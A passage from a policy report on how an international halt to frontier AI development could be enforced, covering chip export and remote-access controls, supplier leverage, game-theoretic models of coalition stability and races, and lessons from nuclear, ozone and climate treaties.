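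The new rule requires a licence for covered chips going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia or about 20 other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre also needs authorisation if it starts using chips it already has to provide that much computing power to these companies, and existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that file monthly reports.

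Cutting off rented computing power is the quickest form of denial, since the customer loses access as soon as the provider acts. By one estimate, Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad. However, the threshold is better suited to slowing a rival in a race than to enforcing a halt, because 750 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take more than five years to reach California's frontier threshold but only about 20 days to reach MIRI's cap.

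The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise companies that selling computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law, apparently believing it needed one. Congress may now pass one. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach provisions against remote access to the annual defence bill. Enforcement abroad depends on foreign data centre operators wanting more American chips, so it would weaken if another supplier could offer good ones.

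### Whether a supplier can act alone

Making a chip requires every step in the supply chain, so in principle any government that controls one step can stop production by itself. A government can't as easily ensure sales by itself, because each supplier depends on parts and tools from other countries. The United States uses this dependence to claim legal authority over some foreign goods that contain enough American content or were made with American technology, even when the goods never enter the United States. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes how the rule based on American technology, called the foreign direct product rule, applies worldwide to controlled chips bound for companies with headquarters in China.

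Dutch decisions on exporting chipmaking machines have tended to match what Washington wanted. In 2019 an EUV machine bound for China had too little American content for the United States to block the sale. According to Amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised it with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. In 2023 the United States restricted two models of DUV machine because they contained American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing a year later, but tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report based on Reuters, notes that the Dutch rules adopted the American wording.

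The current dispute concerns the MATCH Act, part of the defence bill. It would give allies 150 or 240 days, depending on the version, to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools before Washington imposed its own. "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," said the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, referring to ASML's home town. The European Commission has also objected. So far the toolmakers have won one concession. They would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned outright from doing so.

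Forethought, a research group, proposes that if the United States refused to share frontier AI, middle powers should threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought acknowledges that this is far outside mainstream opinion. A threat by one supplier would be hard to believe. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence, and Taiwan would be arming the government that claims its territory. American companies also supply tools to their chip factories, so Washington could retaliate by shutting down the production that the threat depended on. Several suppliers acting together would be harder to punish, but each would have reason to make a separate deal.

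If the United States supports the agreement, it can use its own laws to secure much of the suppliers' cooperation before they join. Their membership would still make restrictions on supply more likely to last, because an American president can waive American rules and a resentful ally may enforce them carelessly. If the United States opposed the agreement, the suppliers could hurt American AI, but they would also do great harm to themselves.

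### Taiwan's treaty problem

Of these four, Taiwan perhaps matters most to the supply chain, but it has the weakest diplomatic standing. The People's Republic of China took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state. Taiwan therefore can't join most treaties, including any that the UN administers on the usual terms.

Governments have found ways to include Taiwan in international agreements despite its disputed status. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and takes part in some fisheries bodies as a "fishing entity". The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that involves the United States, although Taiwan is not a member. This is the closest precedent for what an AI halt would need. Inspectors could check TSMC's production records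 in a similar way, and Taiwan could write the agreement's export limits into its own law.

Agreeing on a text with Beijing would be difficult. If China were a founder, it might insist on speaking for Taiwan, which Taipei would refuse. Members could avoid this by leaving Taiwan out of the text and relying on American law, which already applies to TSMC. The November rule tightened that law by requiring American approval of more of the designers whose advanced chips foundries make. But Huawei's purchase through a shell company shows that a determined buyer can evade the rules, so members would still want inspectors in the factories.

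### If the Netherlands stayed out

Suppose the United States and China agree to halt AI development, and Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Germany accept the rules, but the Netherlands refuses. A rich country with no chip industry also stays out and wants to train models.

It could not buy AI processors or HBM from Dutch companies, which make neither. It could rent chips in Dutch data centres, which would matter within weeks under a cap as low as MIRI's. The United States could respond by extending its remote-access rule to the new customer.

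The outsider could also order lithography machines. Envisioning's *China domestic chip lithography prototype* puts the price of an EUV machine at $380 million and the building time at 18 months. ASML would need German optics and lasers to build it, and the US government would probably claim some control over the American parts. Even if the machine arrived, the buyer would need a factory, American or Japanese tools for the other steps, Japanese chemicals and a source of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC, the most experienced chipmaker in the world, took more than three years to go from breaking ground in Arizona to volume production. China has decades of practice and at least 340 DUV machines but still struggles with yields. A newcomer facing an embargo on everything but lithography would be unlikely to make competitive chips within ten years.

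A Dutch refusal would therefore hardly affect a five-year pause, apart from the rented chips. It would matter more for a halt meant to last decades, because the outsider would have time to find other toolmakers or train its own.

The Netherlands would matter much more if Taiwan also stayed out. TSMC could then sell finished processors to the outsider, and if Korean memory makers sold to it too, the first AI chips might arrive in about half a year. If the Netherlands had joined, members could respond by withholding maintenance from TSMC's machines, which ASML could otherwise keep running. TSMC's yields would then suffer within 12 to 18 months if its machines deteriorated as fast as those in China are expected to.

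## How many members make an agreement stable: free-riding, tipping points and races

If a halt worked, a Dutch government that stayed out would be as safe as the governments that joined, and Dutch companies could keep selling to anyone. A state free-rides when it gets the safety that others' restraint provides without restraining itself. Every government can reason this way, so too few may join for the halt to work.

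The economist Scott Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a country can refuse to sign a treaty, and that no third party can effectively enforce one against a country that signs and then cheats. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member does better by staying in than by leaving.

### Why small groups hold together and large ones don't

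In a model with twenty identical states, each state that complies loses 10 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. If k states comply, each of them has a net gain of 3k − 10, and each outsider gains 3k.

A state that complies alone gives up 10 and gains 3. If three states comply, each still has a net loss of 1, but if four comply, each has a net gain of 2. Four is the smallest group that benefits from restraint even if nobody else joins. The economist Thomas Schelling, who analysed such dilemmas in the 1970s, emphasised this number because a smaller group has no reason to start complying.

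The sixteen outsiders do much better, gaining 12 each. If one of them joined, its gain would fall from 12 to 5. A group of five wouldn't last, since any member could raise its gain from 5 to 12 by leaving.

No state leaves the group of four because, if one did, the other three would lose by continuing. They would stop too, and the state that left would get nothing instead of 2. If one state left a group of five, the other four would still profit and would carry on.

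The four-member agreement produces a total gain of 200 for the twenty states, compared with 1,000 if all twenty complied. With 190 states, the stable group would still be four, and it would produce about 2% of the possible gain.

This reasoning comes from the study of cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) considers an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and cut output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell more at the same high price, so they always earn more than members. The economist George Stigler had earlier observed that every firm encourages someone promoting a merger but does not join it.

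d'Aspremont and colleagues used two conditions for stability:

- **Internal stability:** a member of a cartel of k firms would earn no more by leaving and facing a cartel of k − 1.
- **External stability:** an outsider would earn no more by joining and making it a cartel of k + 1.

They proved that some cartel always meets both conditions if the number of firms is finite. The proof starts with a cartel of one and adds firms until the next firm has no reason to join. In their worked example, the stable cartel has three firms, no matter how many more are in the industry. But if each firm is infinitely small, no cartel is stable, because one departure doesn't affect the price. A halt on frontier AI is closer to the case of a few large firms, since a departure by the United States or China would change what every other member did.

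Environmental economists reached similar conclusions about treaties. Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* found that only a few countries would choose to cooperate on pollution. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) used two models, including one in which countries interact repeatedly and can punish each other. In both, treaties achieved little when many countries shared the resource.

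Payments can enlarge the group, but they can also tempt existing members to leave. In the twenty-state example, the four members could pay a fifth state 8 to join and still come out ahead, because its restraint is worth 12 to them. Each of the original four would then be tempted to leave, since the remaining four could stop the payment and still profit. The 1993 journal version of Carraro and Siniscalco's paper found that payments could bring in more countries, perhaps all of them, but only with some form of commitment.

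Some economists are more optimistic. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the small-coalition view with the view that all countries can form a stable coalition. Much depends on what the remaining members do when a state leaves. If one departure ended the agreement, all twenty states would stay, because leaving would cut a state's gain from 50 to zero. But the other nineteen would gain 47 each by carrying on, so a threat to end the agreement is hard to believe.

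In an AI halt, the threat would be more believable if the state that left was a serious developer, because the others might restart their own programmes out of fear. No state would restart a frontier programme because a minor developer such as Portugal had left.

### Penalties and the tipping point

Now suppose each member imposes a penalty of 1.5 on every outsider, so an outsider facing six members loses 9. The table shows what a state gains from joining or staying out, taking the other states' choices as fixed.

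| Other states that are members | Gain if it joins | Gain outside, no penalties | Gain outside, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 11 | 18 | 9 |
| 19 | 50 | 57 | 28.5 |

Without penalties, a state always gains 7 by staying out, which is the cost of complying minus its own benefit from complying. With penalties, this gain shrinks as membership grows. Four members can impose penalties of only 6, which is too little to outweigh the gain, but five can impose 7.5, which is enough.

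Each member of a coalition of five therefore does better by leaving, because it faces only four others. An outsider, however, faces all five and does better by joining, so the outcome depends on who moves first. A coalition of six keeps its members and attracts everyone else. The membership above which each remaining outsider does better by joining is called a tipping point.

Full participation and no agreement are now both stable outcomes. Barrett describes this as turning participation into a coordination game, in which each state wants to join only if enough others do. An entry-into-force condition can help states coordinate. If the treaty binds nobody until six states have ratified it, a government can ratify early without risking the loss of 10 in a group too small to last. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the best-known treaty that restricted trade with non-members.

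*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) is the most developed proposal of this kind. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and searched for stable coalitions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. His test was stricter than the one for cartels, because a coalition also had to survive several regions switching sides together.

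No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5% achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. Across the 40 combinations that included a tariff, the United States joined in 70%, China in 63% and India in 53%.

Nordhaus calculates that if the carbon price were $25 and all the other rich countries had joined, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining without tariffs. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion, partly by escaping the tariff and partly by charging it to others.

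The $100 result is the most relevant to AI. With medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target because so many regions stayed out. The cost of complying rises steeply as the target gets stricter, while the cost of the tariff stays the same. Similarly, a penalty that would persuade states to share test results might be far too small to persuade a capable state to stop building advanced AI.

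Nordhaus also assumes that small tariffs benefit the countries that charge them and that outsiders do not retaliate. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. Refusing to sell chips costs Nvidia and ASML money, and China has already retaliated against export controls with its own controls on rare earths. If each penalty in the twenty-state example reduced the payoff of the member imposing it by just 0.5, the smallest coalition that keeps its members would rise from six to ten. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may not be credible or legitimate.

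Members could instead withhold a benefit that only the club produces. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) discusses proposals to tie environmental agreements to joint research, so that a country that pollutes loses access to new technology. For AI, the benefit might be shared safety research or access to members' models.

The obligations could also vary between members. Iverson (2024) adds a second tier to Nordhaus's club, in which countries must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price or face tariffs. The stable first tier contains only the United States and the EU, and the scheme achieves about a third of the ideal cut in emissions. Although that would still slow warming, a ban on superintelligence that covered only a third of the capable developers might prevent nothing.

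### When one outsider can ruin everything

In his later work on global public goods, Barrett used the term "weakest-link" for a good that depends on whoever contributes least. Smallpox eradication is the standard example, because the disease could have spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it. If one misaligned superintelligence could disempower everyone, preventing its construction is a weakest-link good among the states able to build one.

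Suppose that six states are capable and that each gives up 10 by holding back. If all six hold back, each receives a benefit of 60, but if even one goes ahead, none of them receives any benefit. A state that expects the other five to hold back gains a net 50 by doing the same and nothing by going ahead. It has no reason to free-ride, because going ahead would destroy its own safety.

The problem becomes trust. A state that expects someone else to cheat would pay 10 for nothing, so it should cheat too. With these numbers, it should comply only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that all the others will. How much it must trust each of them depends on how many there are, if it judges them independently:

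| Other capable states | Confidence needed in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 20 | 91% |

Cheaper training makes a halt harder to sustain, even if every government remains as trustworthy as before. It increases the number of capable states, all of which must trust one another.

In this case, the agreement needs every capable state. Other states can help by restricting chip exports or finding hidden data centres, but their governments may be tempted to leave that work to others. Free-riding on a halt can therefore persist among these supporting states even if it disappears among the main developers.

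In intermediate cases, an agreement might survive one small holdout but not three, or it might survive any holdout for a few years. Nordhaus notes that if the climate had a catastrophic threshold, many different combinations of countries could keep the world below it. Such a coalition might withstand one country leaving but not several moving in and out. His model doesn't include a threshold, so its reassuring results about stability don't apply to an AI catastrophe.

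### When others' restraint makes the race easier to win

The weakest-link example leaves out a reason to go ahead with building superintelligence. A state that does so safely might gain enormous power, and it is more likely to be first if its rivals stop.

A simple model of this choice appears in Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The guarantees in the title are security devices that would let AI chips prove to foreign governments how their owners had used them. Aarne and Petrie imagine two powers that have an agreement, one of which is considering secretly breaking it. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and use three variables:

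- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race and avoiding catastrophe.
- **P(doom)** is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both powers.
- **P(W | D)** is the chance that a power wins if it is the first to defect.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero. Each power then keeps to the agreement if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so a power should defect only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning. If inspectors detect cheating quickly, the other side can respond before the cheater has built much of a lead, and the cheater's chance of winning stays closer to 50%. At 50%, defecting is worth only about 0.68 times as much as the agreement.

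Aarne and Petrie also say that cooperation is stable, whatever the chance of winning, if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W), which would be 67% in the example. Their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W), or 33%, so cooperation is easier than they suggest.

They apply the same reasoning to a power deciding whether to join, and argue that a leader with an 80% chance of winning may still want to, given plausible values. With the values in their own example, however, the leader would not join, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or if concessions from the other side raised the agreement's value to it by more than 8%.

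These margins are small, so modest changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of zero, a state would need about a 68% chance of winning to justify defecting, down from 74%.

The problem is clearer with more than two racers. If six equally capable states each have a one-in-six chance of winning, racing against the other five is worth only about 0.23 to each, so all six would prefer an agreement. But if five stop and the sixth is certain to win, racing is worth 1.35 to it. Each new member therefore makes holding out more attractive to the last capable outsider, which is the reverse of what happens in a climate club.

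### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the prize for winning a race to superintelligence is mostly an illusion. They accept the two assumptions behind the case for an American race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. They then describe three dangers that follow from these assumptions.

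A rival that saw it was losing the race would have a strong reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the leader finished. Secrecy might prevent this, but such a large project would be very difficult to hide. If spies could get in, the rival could steal the work and keep pace, so racing would achieve little.

The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat every other army could also overpower the state that built it. AI would probably have to improve extremely quickly for one state to gain a decisive advantage before others caught up, and that would leave little time to develop ways to control it. Finally, even if the system obeyed its operators, those few people could use it against their own government, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

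Katzke and Futerman conclude that superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome but would race if it expected the other to. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. Their text implies that a state racing alone gets 2 and the state that held back gets 0, although the printed table swaps these two numbers. With the text's payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do so. If that were right, even quite unreliable inspections could be good enough.

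The result depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma.

Another example in the same paper shows how a worried government might still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they would build it, because the first risk is smaller. An agreement would change their decision only if it convinced them that the chance of China building one was below 10%. The argument that racing defeats itself is strongest if leaders also take the risks of war and a coup seriously.

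### Newer models

Most models published in 2026 still have two players, but they treat the race in more detail. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states that each choose to race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and it measures the harm from catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

Their formulas give thresholds for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, when there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. A mutual pause is stable only if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual racing is also stable, so each state needs to trust the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other kept racing.

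Under the formulas, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would join a pause almost regardless of how bad catastrophe would be, but the laggard would join only if catastrophe were at least 3.1 times as bad as winning is good. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the leader stayed out instead. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues assume that the leader keeps its better odds during a mutual pause, while Aarne and Petrie assume an agreement that treats both sides equally. A freeze would therefore appeal more to Washington, and an agreement that shared AI's benefits would appeal more to Beijing.

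In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading company's AI moves further ahead of that research. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

When the risk from racing is low, both companies race. When it is high, they can sustain a pace that matches safety research, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. If the companies start level with safety research, both prefer to keep pace with it when the yearly risk from racing is greater than the profit growth they would give up. For instance, if racing increased profits by 20% a year and safety research moved at half the companies' top speed, keeping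 pace would mean giving up about 10% growth a year, so the yearly risk would have to exceed about 10%.

In this model, the prospect of a shared disaster and the threat that a rival will start racing again can be enough to sustain the slower pace without an outside authority to enforce it. But Fudenberg and Koh find that the slower pace is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. This supports rules requiring developers to disclose what their internal models can do.

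Models with more players are less developed. Roussel and colleagues leave them to future work but expect additional states to make a pause harder. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a laboratory race game from two companies to more. A company that develops unsafely moves 1.5 steps each round instead of one, but builds up a risk of losing everything it has earned. Only that company bears the risk, so the game cannot show how several states would act if one failure harmed them all.

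*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a two-player experiment with the same speeds, found that falling behind led players to develop unsafely. This fits the finding that a laggard can be harder to persuade than a leader, although volunteers playing for a prize are a weak guide to how governments behave.

### Which assumptions fit AI

How many members an agreement needs depends first on whether a single project could cause a global catastrophe, as the weakest-link example assumes. If the main danger is instead accidents or cyberattacks, free-riding is the main obstacle, and a club with penalties can work without every country joining.

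The value of winning is also uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions the sceptical view that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change an economy. If so, the first state to build superintelligence might gain only a modest lead, and U(W) would be close to 1. States would have less reason to race, but Katzke and Futerman's argument would also be much weaker, because it relies on the winner gaining a decisive advantage.

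Governments act on their beliefs about the risk, and those beliefs may differ. Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If a state put the risk at 5%, valued winning at 1.5 and was certain to win, it would value racing at about 1.43, so it would race. Among six capable states, the least worried one could therefore break an agreement that the other five badly wanted.

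Roussel and colleagues believe concern is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. Since they wrote, the heads of several leading American AI companies have supported slowing development to give safety research time to catch up, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. But two months later in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global AI regulation, so company leaders' fears don't yet seem to have changed the American government's calculation.

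For a halt on superintelligence, race models seem to best describe the problem among the few capable states, while club models are more useful for everyone else. A small tariff might persuade a country with no frontier developer to accept inspections, but it would hardly deter a government that expected to dominate the world. Withholding chips could do more, because it lowers the holdout's chance of winning the race. In Aarne and Petrie's example, cutting the leader's chance from 80% to 70% would reduce the value of racing from 1.08 to about 0.95, making joining the better choice.

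## What earlier treaties required of their membership, and what happened

The twenty-state example has a clear tipping point because its payoffs are invented. Real negotiators have to guess how many countries, or which ones, must ratify a treaty for it to work, and they write that guess into the treaty's conditions for entry into force.

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Opened for signature | Took effect |
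|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (Article IX) | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 other signatories | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| MARPOL convention on pollution from ships (Article 15) | 15 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage | January 1974 | October 1983, in amended form |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (Article 16) | 11 states or regional bodies with at least two-thirds of 1986 world consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 |
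| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (Article XIV) | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases (Article 25) | 55 states, including industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | March 1998 | February 2005 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (Article 15) | Any 50 states | September 2017 | January 2021 |

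The nuclear ban treaty at the bottom of the table needed only a set number of members to take effect, whichever states they were. It now has 75 parties, but as Finke notes, no state with nuclear weapons has signed it, so it has so far bound only states with none of their own to give up. Its supporters hope it will make the weapons less respectable, but it could take decades to tell whether it does.

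### The test ban's 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion. Its drafters wanted to bind every state that might be able to build a bomb, so they listed 44 participants in that year's negotiations that had nuclear power stations or research reactors. The list includes Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire as well as the nuclear powers (*Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, NPT Briefing Book, 2026).

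Britain insisted on this formula, and Russia would not join without China, according to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported at the time that India had wanted to tie the treaty's entry into force to a timetable for nuclear disarmament. Instead, the list included India. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said India would not sign, "not now, not ever", while the clause remained. India then blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Belgium adopted the text as a national draft, Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, and the Assembly approved it by 158 votes to three.

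This got around India's veto over the text, but India could still keep the treaty from taking effect. The Acronym Institute's *Objectives and Implementation* warned soon afterwards of a "legal limbo", and 30 years later the treaty is still not in force. In August 2026 the news agency AP counted 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 required states were missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Members can't amend the list to drop a reluctant state, because the amendment procedure starts only once the treaty is in force.

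India's refusal and the length of the list only partly explain why the test ban treaty is not in force. If the treaty had required ratification by only the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, it would still be missing the United States, China and Russia.

Yet nuclear testing has almost stopped. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban treaty's organisation, told the UN that states had set off more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out all the confirmed tests since the treaty opened for signature, and none of them had signed it.

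The treaty was not the only reason testing stopped. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped by 1992, and France and China finished their last series in 1996, before they signed. But the treaty probably made it harder to start again. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, and neither country has tested since. China's timing is a concern for anyone negotiating an AI halt, because a developer that expects a ban has the same reason to finish its biggest training runs first.

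The treaty's organisation also built most of its monitoring network without waiting for the missing ratifications. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that more than 90% of the planned 337 facilities were ready. Russia hosts 32 of them and has kept sending data since it revoked its ratification.

However, the network has limits. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The NPT Briefing Book says the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that it recorded two far smaller tremors that day, 12 seconds apart. The Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR found a signal that it estimated would correspond to 3 to 15 tonnes if it came from an ordinary underground explosion. If the testers had muffled the shock, the explosion could have been several hundred tonnes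 or more. The signal could also have come from an earthquake.

Inspectors at the site might settle the question, but the treaty allows inspections only after it takes effect. An easier condition for taking effect would not have solved this problem. If any 100 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have been in force long ago, but China could have stayed out and refused inspections.

President Trump has threatened to resume American nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) warns that this would probably lead others to test too. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but it was chemical and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

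There is good reason to make an AI halt take effect only once the United States and China have joined, but requiring any other state to join first would tie the halt to that state's other disputes. Egypt, for example, links its position on the test ban to Israel's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that supplies chips or hosts data centres could be a valuable member of an AI agreement without having the power to stop it from taking effect.

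### Counting shares of ozone chemicals, ships and carbon

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its entry clause, published in UNEP's official text as *Article 16*, requires members to account for at least two-thirds of global consumption in 1986, but doesn't name any states that must join. A single country could therefore block the protocol only if it consumed more than a third of that total. Enough states ratified the protocol for it to take effect as planned on 1 January 1989, according to a note in the copy held by Qanoon, an Omani legal database.

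When a treaty requires members with a certain combined share of emissions, one large state's refusal can make another's membership essential. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions ratified it. The United States, with 36.1%, rejected the protocol in 2001, which left 63.9%. Russia had 17.4%, so the others could reach only 46.5% without it. This gave Russia an effective veto. It ratified in late 2004, months after the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. Its Kyoto target required it to do almost nothing, because its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry.

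What a treaty counts also matters. MARPOL counted ships by country of registration, and in the 1970s Liberia had the world's largest merchant fleet because foreign owners registered their ships there. Only three states had ratified by 1976. Negotiators then let members postpone the difficult rules on chemicals carried in bulk, and the convention took effect in 1983. Members also apply the rules to visiting ships from non-member states, so a shipowner gains little by registering in one.

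For an AI agreement, the obvious share to count would be compute. The 2025 survey of AI supercomputers found that the United States has 75% of their total performance worldwide and China has 15%. If those figures are right, a two-thirds rule could let an agreement take effect without China. Only a threshold above 85% would make China's membership necessary. An agreement to halt AI development would do better to require both countries by name and perhaps count shares for everyone else.

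### How much the ozone treaty's trade limits achieved

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with non-members. Article 4 required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year. Later rules banned exports of the chemicals to non-members, and imports from them of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could be exempted if it showed that it was complying with the protocol's controls, so the restrictions penalised pollution more than non-membership. Every UN member state has since joined.

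Economists disagree about how much the trade limits contributed. Scott Barrett gives them much of the credit. As more countries joined, each outsider lost more suppliers and customers, which is how penalties create a tipping point. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, fits this account well because it joined in 1992, before the limits on such products took effect.

Funding better explains why India and China joined the Montreal Protocol. Both refused to join until richer members agreed in 1990 to pay for developing countries' switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. The initial fund was $240 million over three years, of which $80 million depended on the two countries joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply.

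Neither explanation helps much in understanding why the largest consumers founded the treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts in CFCs were roughly what governments would have made in their own interest, so the protocol may have been more symbolic than it looked. The United States expected to avoid many skin cancers at a modest cost, and its largest CFC producer, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements.

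The evidence can't cleanly separate these causes. The trade limits and the fund came within about a year of each other, and most developing countries joined after both were in place. A trade threat that works also leaves little evidence, because the country joins before anyone carries it out. The limits probably mattered for exporters, but it would be a mistake to expect a chip embargo alone to repeat Montreal's success.

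Montreal's demands also started small. Its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, set no binding limits. The protocol's 1987 text (FCDO, 1990) required a freeze at 1986 levels, then a cut of half in the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, members agreed to eliminate those CFCs. Each step was easier because companies had found more substitutes since the last one.

### India outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

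The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed fewer of the important states to take effect than the test ban did. There were five nuclear powers in 1968, but the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* required only three of them to ratify, along with 40 other states. The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970, according to IAEA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970), and France and China did not join until 22 years later, in 1992. If it had needed all five, it might have been stalled for those years, as the test ban has been.

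Early opposition was also a poor predictor of which states would stay out. According to an IAEA bulletin, when the UN General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, four states voted against it and 21 abstained, including Argentina, Brazil, France and India. All 25 except India have since joined.

India objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let some countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the date would require the consent of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, among others.

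The main exporters of nuclear technology responded to India's nuclear test by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 its members refused most nuclear trade with any country, other than the five recognised nuclear powers, that did not open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. By 2008 the restrictions had left India's nuclear power stations short of uranium and running at roughly half capacity, but they had not stopped India from testing again in 1998 or building an arsenal.

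George W. Bush's administration then decided it wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China. In September 2008 it persuaded the group's 45 members to grant India a waiver, which let India import reactors and fuel without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. In return, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under international inspection and to continue its voluntary halt on testing.

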